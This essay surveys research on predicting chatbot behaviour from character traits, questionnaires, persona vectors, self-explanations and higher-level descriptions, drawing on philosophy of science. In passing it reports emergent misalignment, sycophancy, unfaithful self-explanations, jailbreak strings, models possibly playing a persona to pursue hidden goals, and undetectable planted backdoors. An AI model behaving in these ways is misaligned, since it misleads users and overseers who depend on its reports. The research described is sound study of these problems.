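A network's past test results are most useful for predicting its behaviour on inputs that resemble the tests. People also predict how others will act in situations they have never observed, by reasoning from character. Someone who thinks a colleague is honest will expect her to report a billing error in her favour, even if they have never seen her do so. The same kind of reasoning, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, would describe a chatbot very briefly, and anybody could use the description without access to the chatbot's weights or activations. But a network's architecture does not guarantee that its outputs will be consistent with each other in the way a person's actions are.

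### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why traits might predict the behaviour of AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including novels and arguments on web forums. To continue an argument well, it has to keep track of what each speaker wants and believes, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it to give the replies they prefer. On this account, that training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the chatbot does.

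This account can be used to forecast behaviour in new situations. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, it should also dislike being retrained to answer them. The account can also be used to forecast the effects of training. Each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input.

The best-known evidence is an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a desire to harm people. This is less surprising if the training taught a character trait rather than just bad programming, since someone who puts security holes in a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure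 code, the broad effect disappeared, although the code was the same. This fits the explanation, since writing insecure code on request is a sign of obedience rather than malice.

Models can also learn how a character behaves from statements about it. One team trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

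In copies of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found an internal feature that became more active after the harmful training. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model could already simulate.

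Marks and colleagues mostly use the account to explain results that researchers already had, which is easier than forecasting them. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often such forecasts come true. The rule also leaves much to the forecaster's judgement, because a malicious programmer, a careless one and a sarcastic one might all write insecure code but would behave differently elsewhere.

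Assistants also do things that almost no character would. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Some near-gibberish strings can make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in these cases the network is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly, just as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C cannot write a character who knows better. Even if they are right, a forecaster who relied on the character alone would have been wrong each time. Forecasters also need a description of what the network can do, such as the ability scales.

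The three researchers are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. If so, the character sketch could fit everything the chatbot did in tests but mispredict its behaviour when those goals required it to act differently.

### Questionnaires and conduct

To use a character sketch, a forecaster must first identify the traits. Psychologists often use questionnaires, which predict some of people's behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaires also predict the behaviour of language models. They gave 12 chatbots a standard questionnaire for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another for self-regulation, the ability to control one's own behaviour.

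The same models then did tasks adapted from psychological experiments. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether the models changed their answers. Other tasks measured social bias and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

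Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share was somewhat higher for larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance.

The researchers also told models to adopt a trait. When told to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users' opinions about as often as before. One analysis used each measure to predict whether a model had received the instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52 (e^3.95), while the same increase in giving in to users multiplied them by about 1.03 (e^0.03). With other wordings of the instruction, the factor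 for giving in to users was at most about 1.4.

These results are strong evidence against using a chatbot's questionnaire answers the way psychologists use a person's, but weaker evidence that the answers contain no useful information. If a trait reliably predicted the opposite of the behaviour it predicts in people, that would count as a failure here, but a forecaster who knew about the reversal could still use it. The analysis of each model also compared runs of that same model under different prompts and sampling settings. Further training had made the questionnaire scores more stable, so there was less variation to relate to behaviour. Comparing models with very different characters might have given clearer results.

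The questionnaire results are consistent with the persona account, because a character may describe itself inaccurately. The result with instructions is harder to explain this way, since changing the character should change the behaviour. One possible reply is that an agreeable person can be pleasant to somebody without adopting their views on a moral dilemma. But if traits are this loosely tied to actions, they don't help much in predicting a particular action.

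### Traits measured inside the network

Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's activations instead of asking the model about it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as "evil", sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. The strength of a trait is how far an activation extends in its direction. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the direction for sycophancy were (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 1) would then have a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If further training changed that activation to (5, 2), the strength would rise to 4.6.

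According to Marks and colleagues, adding a trait's vector to a model's activations causes the corresponding behaviour. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt can strengthen or weaken the trait. The "evil" vector breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on ordinary text about those subjects.

Representing a trait as a direction in the model's activations gives the trait word a meaning that researchers can check. A developer could measure how far a batch of training data moves the model in the direction for sycophancy, to forecast whether the trained model will flatter its users more. A rise from 2.6 to 4.6 would indicate only that flattery is likely to increase. To forecast how often the model would flatter people, the developer would also need records of earlier shifts and the behaviour that followed.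 Unlike a questionnaire, the method requires access to the activations.

### The share of errors an explanation removes

A user without that access can still ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply may be false, as it was when Llama described a made-up calculation for a prime number the user had supplied. But a partly false explanation might help someone predict the model's next answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this help with normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. A predictor, which in their study is another language model, receives a question, the first model's answer and a similar second question. It forecasts the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. If these forecasts have accuracies A₀ and A₁,

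NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictor is right on 700 of 1,000 questions without the explanations and on 790 with them. The explanations have reduced its errors from 300 to 210, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. This is a net figure. The explanations might, for example, have corrected 120 forecasts and spoiled 30. A score of 100% means that every forecast made with the explanations is right, and a negative score means that the explanations spoil more forecasts than they correct. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If A₀ is 98%, a change of one percentage point in A₁ changes NSG by 50 points.

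Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of two-answer questions from seven datasets. Six datasets described a person or patient and asked for a prediction, such as whether the patient had heart disease. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The two questions in a pair usually differed in only one or two details, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. Both questions came from real data, which avoided impossible combinations of details.

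Explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models. The gains, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG was highest for the diabetes questions, at 42.8%, and lowest for the car dilemmas, at 6.0%.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models sample their answers randomly. Always predicting Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have given an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the explanations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Better explanations could therefore still remove many errors.

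All five predictors were wrong after reading about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A rule of sparing the women would have predicted both choices, but the stated principle predicted only the first.

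### Does a model know more about itself?

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, even one from a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models in each family, and predictors from outside both families.

The idea for the test came from Binder and colleagues' 2025 work on self-prediction, which studied whether models can learn to report facts about themselves. If a model has privileged access to such facts, it should be a better source on its own behaviour than an outside model that sees only the first model's inputs and outputs, even if the outside model is more capable. Mayne and colleagues applied the same comparison to explanations, and measured the advantage by how much the explanations helped a third model.

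| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did in every family, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the differences included zero. But the other model's explanation still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that an outsider could provide, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease.

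The remaining advantage may not require a model to observe its own workings. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their explanations can draw on that text. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models do not reason in this way and still had one. A model might also explain its answer by working through the question again. Because it uses the same weights both times, it would tend to rely on the same details, so its explanation would fit the model better than an outsider's, even if it contained no record of how the model reached its first answer. The advantage was small, and for forecasting its size matters more than its source.

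### Human and machine judges

How much an explanation helps also depends on who makes the prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" in seven ways, for example by changing "all" to "some" or by adding background facts. Judges predicted how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3 70B would answer the altered question. In the baseline, they saw the original question, the model's answer to it and the altered question, but no explanation.

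Explanations raised a weaker machine judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge had less to gain because it already predicted the models fairly well. For instance, when the alteration added background facts, its baseline accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would give 50%, so the weaker judge's low baseline makes its large gain less impressive. The judges could also decide they had too little information to infer an answer, so some of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to answer.

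People took a similar test with 50 of the original questions and explanations from GPT-4. Their instructions were to predict a "robot's" answer, not to give their own. Explanations improved their accuracy too, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to machine judges.

In this study, it made little difference whether a model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. In a second study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a large difference. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The baseline again left out only the explanation. These are the gains in the percentage of predicted answers that matched exactly:

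| What the judge also received | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The passage's most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

A separate method identified the influential sentence by removing or changing parts of the passage and recording how the answer changed. This sentence helped much more than the model's own justification. When another language model rewrote this kind of evidence in more fluent prose, the gain fell to about two points.

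The reasoning seems to help mainly because it contains information about the passage. In one case, the judge first expected a model to give a date for the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The model's reasoning included a fact any careful reader could have noticed, that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. With that reasoning, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself.

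### When the predictor ignores the explanation

A machine predictor may also solve the task itself and assume that the other model will give the same answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. Language models had to predict the classifiers' outputs with the help of explanations, which were concepts, highlighted words or written justifications. The baseline was the same prompt without the explanations.

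To make the test harder, the researchers balanced it so that the classifier was wrong on half the texts. A predictor that always gave the correct class would then match the classifier 50% of the time. Yet predictors given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a predictor must share at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%. It can do this without information about the classifier if the same texts mislead both.

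Adding explanations changed few predictions. On some biographies, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs against it. The first description is much more informative, but both methods scored 71.2%.

An earlier version of the test replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another one. They wrote an explanation that only linked "Class_0" to the word "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real method because the predictor could use it to work out what the label meant.

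If a predictor ignores a useful explanation, A₁ stays close to A₀ and NSG is close to zero. NSG can also be high when an explanation is uninformative about the model, if it supplies other information the predictor lacks. Subtracting the baseline does not correct this second error, but comparing explanations from several models can reveal it.

### Training the explanation or the behaviour

Developers can also train a model so that its descriptions of itself match what it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) first tried this with imaginary coins. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out the results of flipping 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 40 of the coins, the training included flips but never the probability. Llama learned to produce realistic flips for these coins but could not state their probabilities accurately. R² between the stated probability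 and the share of heads in its own flips was −0.23, worse than giving the average for every coin.

The researchers then rewarded Llama when a stated probability fitted its own flips. If h flips are heads and t are tails, a stated probability p earns

(h log p + t log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

For 70 heads and 30 tails, the average log-probability per flip is −0.611 when p is 0.7 and −0.693 when p is 0.5, so the accurate report scores higher. R² rose to 0.65, and it was 0.64 for ten coins that the researchers had left out of this stage. Llama's weights therefore contained the information needed to produce the flips before Llama could reliably report it.

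In a second experiment, Llama wrote rules for when it would refuse requests, for example about privacy. Pres and colleagues then trained one copy to write rules that fitted its behaviour and another to behave as its rules required. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether each copy would refuse them. The baseline here was the request alone, without the rule. The last column follows from the two before it:

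| What the researchers trained | Accuracy without the rule | NSG | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | −9% | About 71% |
| The rules | 73.2% | 81% | About 95% |
| The behaviour | 78.5% | −29% | About 72% |

Training the rules made them very useful for predicting Llama's behaviour, but hardly changed how predictable Llama was without them. When the behaviour was trained instead, Llama became easier to predict without the rule, but reading the rule made Gemini's forecasts worse. The original rules were vague, so training Llama to follow them probably made it more like the generally cautious chatbot Gemini already expected. A related method, which rewarded behaviour that a judge approved of without seeing any rule, raised forecasting accuracy without the rule further, to 81.5%.

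NSG alone would therefore be misleading about the copy whose behaviour was trained. That copy's NSG fell from −9% to −29%, although a forecaster who ignored its rules could predict the copy better than the original. The change also made the model safer, reducing the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 15% to 0.5%.

Training the rules was much less effective for another model, Qwen3 8B, which complied with almost every request in the training data. A vague rule fits such data as well as a precise one, because it doesn't have to identify the requests that the model would refuse.

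## The argument that higher-level descriptions predict better

Most people who forecast a chatbot rely on its test results or apparent character. Often they have no choice, because the company keeps the weights private. But there is also a general argument for preferring a higher-level description even when the weights are available:

1. Every real predictor has a limited budget of computation, data and access.
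2. Many weight settings give the same behaviour, so most of the detail in the weights makes no difference to it.
3. A description that leaves out this detail is cheaper to learn and use.
4. Such a description loses little that matters for the target.
5. Therefore, it predicts the target better than the weights do within the same budget.

The argument depends on computation being limited. With unlimited computation, a forecaster who had the weights could derive any summary of them, and so would never do worse than one who had only the summary. Facts from outside the network, such as what its users tend to ask, can improve a forecast, but a fair comparison gives them to both forecasters.

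### Pegs, money and dinner guests

The argument comes from the philosophy of science. In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave a simple example, which *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* describes with measurements. A solid, rigid round peg 1 inch across will not go through a square hole with a diagonal of 1 inch, because the sides of the hole are only 1/√2 inches long, or about 0.71. Somebody who calculated the motion of every atom in the peg would reach the same prediction far more slowly, and would have to repeat the calculation for a peg made of another material.

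Fodor (1974) makes a similar point about money in *Special Sciences*. Gresham's law is the economic rule that people spend bad money and hoard good money. People can pay with strings of shell beads, banknotes or signed cheques, which have almost nothing in common physically. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all payments would be an endless list of unrelated cases and would not capture Gresham's law.

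In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. One of them competes with a human forecaster. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a phone call. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same forecast, but has to calculate details such as how the car slows down at a crossing five miles away and avoids a collision.

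Dennett argues that Martians who used only physics would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker ordered 500 shares, the Martians could predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone. But they would not notice that countless other movements, or even another person's order, would have had the same effect on the market.

The detailed forecaster makes no mistake in any of these examples, but the higher-level forecast takes less work and covers more cases, such as pegs of other materials and currencies that don't exist yet. Covering more cases could matter for chatbots, because a description of a chatbot's habits may still apply after a company releases a new version and the old weights are out of date. However, the human's forecast also relied on a lifetime's knowledge of families and dinners, and people have much less experience of chatbots.

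Philosophers disagree about whether higher-level sciences exist only because human abilities are limited. Fodor argued that they exist because of how the world is put together. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, replies that Fodor wavers between a claim about our knowledge and a claim about the world, and finds the claim about the world "immensely implausible". Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates the question of whether physics can explain every event that the other sciences can from the question of whether it can explain all their laws. A forecast of one network's output concerns a single event, and the weights are clearly enough for that. The argument about prediction therefore depends only on the weaker claim that forecasters have limited resources.

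### When running the network is cheap

Everyone has limited compute, but often enough to run the network. A user who wants to know its answer to one known prompt can send the prompt and read the answer. Forecasting the answer from a higher-level description may not take less compute. In most of the experiments with self-explanations, the predictor was another language model, so each forecast also required forward passes.

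But computation is only one of the limits on running a model to see what it will do. Nobody can run a model on prompts that users have not written yet. If the model is an agent that acts in the world, running it can also cause the harm that the forecast was meant to prevent. For example, a bank that tested whether an agent would steal by giving it access to real accounts would be risking the theft. A simulated bank would be safer, but the agent might behave differently there. These limits therefore matter most for future inputs and irreversible actions, and very little for a single answer that anyone can get by running the model.

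### Detail that seems to make no difference

Many weight settings certainly give the same function. It is less certain that most of the detail in the weights has no effect on the output, because some of it may matter on inputs that people have not tried. For example, the terms that distinguish Network B from Network A are zero unless an input is negative.

A defender of the argument can reply that a good description includes the conditions under which it holds. Dennett's example is an alarm clock. Almost anybody can use the alarm setting to predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, as long as the clock operates as designed. Predicting what it would do when full of liquid helium requires physics. Putnam's description also holds only if the peg and board are solid and rigid.

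This reply works less well for chatbots, because nobody can yet list the conditions under which a description such as "it is honest" holds. People also search for inputs that make such descriptions fail, whereas few people try to make their clocks fail.

Another difficulty is that detail can be irrelevant in two ways. Some details, such as the order of a network's hidden units, never affect the system's future. Others affect its future but not the answer to the forecaster's question.

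### Simple forecasts of complicated automata

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce rows that look random. Stephen Wolfram, who studied and numbered the rules, suggested that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the row after a million steps much faster than by computing every step.

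Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such automata become predictable if one ignores the details. They divided each row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a label, and looked for a new rule that worked on the labels alone. It had to satisfy

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a))

for every starting row a. Here f is one step of the original rule, P replaces blocks with labels, and g is one step of the new rule. In other words, running the original for N steps and then labelling the result must give the same labels as labelling the row first and running the new rule for one step.

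Rule 146 shows how this can succeed. It produces a 1 from the patterns 001, 100 and 111 and a 0 from the other five, and its rows look random. Three 1s in a row can come only from five one step earlier, and therefore from nine three steps earlier. Suppose each block has three cells and is labelled 1 only if all three are 1. A block is then labelled 1 exactly when it and both its neighbours were labelled 1 three steps earlier. For example, the nine cells 111 111 110 turn the middle block into 110 after three steps, so its label changes from 1 to 0.

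The new rule is rule 128, which makes long forecasts easy. After t steps of this rule, a block is labelled 1 only if the 2t + 1 blocks centred on it were all labelled 1 at the start, so there is no need to calculate the steps in between.

This forecast is exact but not very informative. If each cell starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance that a block is labelled 1 is 1 in 512 after one step on the labels and 1 in 32,768 after two. A forecaster would soon predict 0 for almost every block, while the cells inside the blocks kept changing in complicated ways.

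Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the search failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or only because it needed more computing power. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, which also weakens the result. Of the 256 rules, they knew of such a proof only for rule 110, which has a predictable but trivial coarse version. Its label is 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for every other block. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after the start every label is 0.

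A later and longer paper by Israeli and Goldenfeld, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example. Its automaton has 14 possible values per cell and can imitate any other cellular automaton, so it has no general shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the unspecified parts of its rule in a particular way and found a coarse version with four labels that never change. These labels track three kinds of lasting structure and ignore everything else.

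To measure how much detail never matters in rule 146, the researchers in the same paper merged blocks only if the difference between them had no effect on the automaton's later behaviour. This removed 2 of the 64 possible six-cell blocks and about a third of the possible eleven-cell blocks (652 of 2,048). The step to rule 128 discards much more detail, reducing the eight possible three-cell blocks to two labels. The discarded differences can spread through the whole row, but they never change the labels.

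Many weight settings give the same behaviour, but this supports the case for higher-level descriptions much less than it seems to. Ignoring the order of 32 hidden units, which doesn't affect the output, saves less than 1% of the bits in their weights, so exact symmetries alone don't make a description short. Most of the saving has to come from leaving out detail that affects some outputs, and whether a forecaster can do without that detail depends on what they are predicting.

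Israeli and Goldenfeld also found evidence that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. They suggest this is because one short rule governs every cell, which makes the behaviour of large blocks highly structured. Their result shows that a complicated system can have simple large-scale behaviour, but it doesn't show that a language model does, because a trained network has a different weight on every link.

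### The cost of finding a description

A short description takes little computation to use, but someone has to find it first. With blocks of N cells and two labels, Israeli and Goldenfeld had 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 possible labellings, excluding the two that give every block the same label. There are 254 for blocks of three cells, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 4.3 billion for blocks of five. They checked every labelling only for blocks of up to four cells.

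The cost of the search can be compared with what it saves. Suppose finding a description costs F, each forecast from the weights costs c_W, and each forecast from the description costs c_D. The description pays for itself after

n = F / (c_W − c_D)

forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 took about six minutes to translate the Breakout network into Python. If the translation saved a hundred-thousandth of a second per move, it would repay those six minutes only after 36 million moves.

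This objection is weaker when many people can use the same description. A company can test a chatbot once and publish the results for millions of users. Some descriptions also take almost no extra work, because people already know words such as "cautious" and what they imply. Translating a network into code may also be worth the effort even if it never saves computing time, because an engineer can check the rules for cases that no test has covered.

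A description that is easy to use can also add no new information. Dennett points out that one could describe a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. The forecast would be right, but everybody already knew that the lectern would not move. Forecasts from a trait description therefore also need to be compared with a baseline.

### Errors in rare cases

The claim that a short description loses little is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, though people have long tried. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the rules for Go have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set leaves out much useful information.

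For example, suppose a game has a million useful rules, and the kth most useful one prevents 1/k as many mistakes as the first. A book with the best thousand rules would prevent only about 52% of the mistakes that the full set prevents, and a book with the best ten thousand would prevent about 68%.

The same researchers expect networks that do complicated tasks to be just as hard to summarise, because most of what they learn comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. As of 2019, networks trained on ImageNet could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

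A forecaster can predict some of a network's behaviour without doing everything the network does. Dennett notes that his strategy of treating a system as a rational agent often fails to predict a chess player's exact move, but it can narrow the many legal moves to about half a dozen sensible ones. Similarly, it may predict which side a politician will take, though not the exact words. A rule such as "it will choose a sensible move" can therefore help a forecaster even though it is useless for playing well.

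Some networks also have a simple structure that makes a short description accurate. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network of 5,000 units without activation functions whose connections keep its activity within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe the state of all the units. Researchers would have to test a language model before assuming the same of it.

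A description that is accurate on average may still be wrong in the cases that matter most. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. The description "It refuses dangerous requests" is right 99.99% of the time, but wrong in every case that a safety team is looking for. These errors are more of a problem than random ones because they are all in the same direction, so a higher average accuracy might not reduce the number of harmful answers that the team misses.

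A forecaster can respond with a description designed for rare cases, such as the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues used to forecast the riskiest query. These probabilities are still a higher-level description, because the forecaster needs no access to weights or activations. Examining the weights might not solve the problem either. Theoretical results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviour that no feasible testing or inspection of the weights would reveal.

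### Starting from the top or from the parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott use a similar argument to criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its units and circuits. They compare AI models to the weather, living things and the human mind. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore recommend starting with large-scale properties and working down only as far as necessary.

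They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a much smaller model that did the same.

Advocates of higher-level descriptions support these arguments with past results from interpretability research. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Models also often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests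 that the individual parts matter less than how they are organised.

The argument from size applies to every short description, including higher-level ones. The AI Frontiers article warns that compression loses the rare cases in which a model is most likely to be dangerous, but "this model is honest" leaves out even more than a circuit diagram does. The comparison with meteorology is also less helpful than it looks. Traditional weather forecasts ignore molecules, but they come from detailed physical equations that computers solve for a huge number of points, and those calculations are far too long to count as a short description.

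Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which also uses the network's internal activity. Much like persona vectors, it measures and adjusts traits such as honesty through patterns of activity across many units. The dispute is therefore mostly about which internal level to study first. A forecaster who has only a chatbot's answers could not use either approach.

Defenders of predicting from the parts can point out that higher-level rules have exceptions, which usually have lower-level explanations. Fodor accepted this, although he defended the higher-level sciences. In his account, a rule such as "A leads to B" holds because each of the many physical forms of A leads to some physical form of B. If one form of A leads to something else, the rule has an exception, and only the lower level can explain why. Similarly, a chatbot may represent dangerous requests with many patterns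 of activations, nearly all of which lead to a refusal. The rule "it refuses dangerous requests" can't be used to predict the exceptions, but a study of the activations might reveal them.

*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* points out that an error in a program explains the same fault on every computer that runs the program, whatever the hardware. But only a description of the hardware explains faults caused by vibration, and it also shows what machines running different programs have in common. Each level is more general than the other in some respect, so neither can replace the other for every prediction.

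Another defence of studying the parts is that it may lead researchers to a better high-level description. Nobody has shown that a dependable level exists above features and simple circuits in large language models. If such a level exists, knowledge of the parts could help researchers recognise it. Otherwise, researchers who start with high-level descriptions may find only rules of thumb, which can be useful but will fail without warning.

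The article's judgement that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. On some tests where a model was hiding information, activation oracles have since matched or beaten methods that only question the model. The article's advice about where to start has held up better for forecasting ordinary behaviour, because full replacement models built from features still match the original model too rarely to predict even a short text.

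### Describing the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording recommend a different kind of short description, one that gives the network's architecture, learning rule and loss, and treats the weights as the result of applying these to data. Their reason is that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights.

They also explain why the common comparison with a gas may mislead people who hope to describe a trained network simply. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. A brain cell may be unique, and its state can depend on events as far back as the animal's birth. Each weight in a trained network likewise has its own value and history. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough description might still predict something simple,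 such as eye movements, but doubt that a compact one could reproduce what a brain does in complicated surroundings.

A description of the training can be very useful for some forecasts. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective alone that GPT-4 would do better when the right answer was common text. Zhong and colleagues could largely predict from the architecture whether a network would learn the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. An engineer who wants to know what more data or a different loss would do also needs the training rule, because the finished weights contain little information about networks that nobody has trained yet.

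The training code is less useful for predicting what one particular network will do. It is short only because it leaves out the training data, which may be larger than the network itself. Getting an exact forecast from the code and the data would mean training the network again, which takes far more computation than running the finished one. The random seed can also matter. Nobody could have told from the training code which of the 100 copies of BERT would do well on the swapped sentences.
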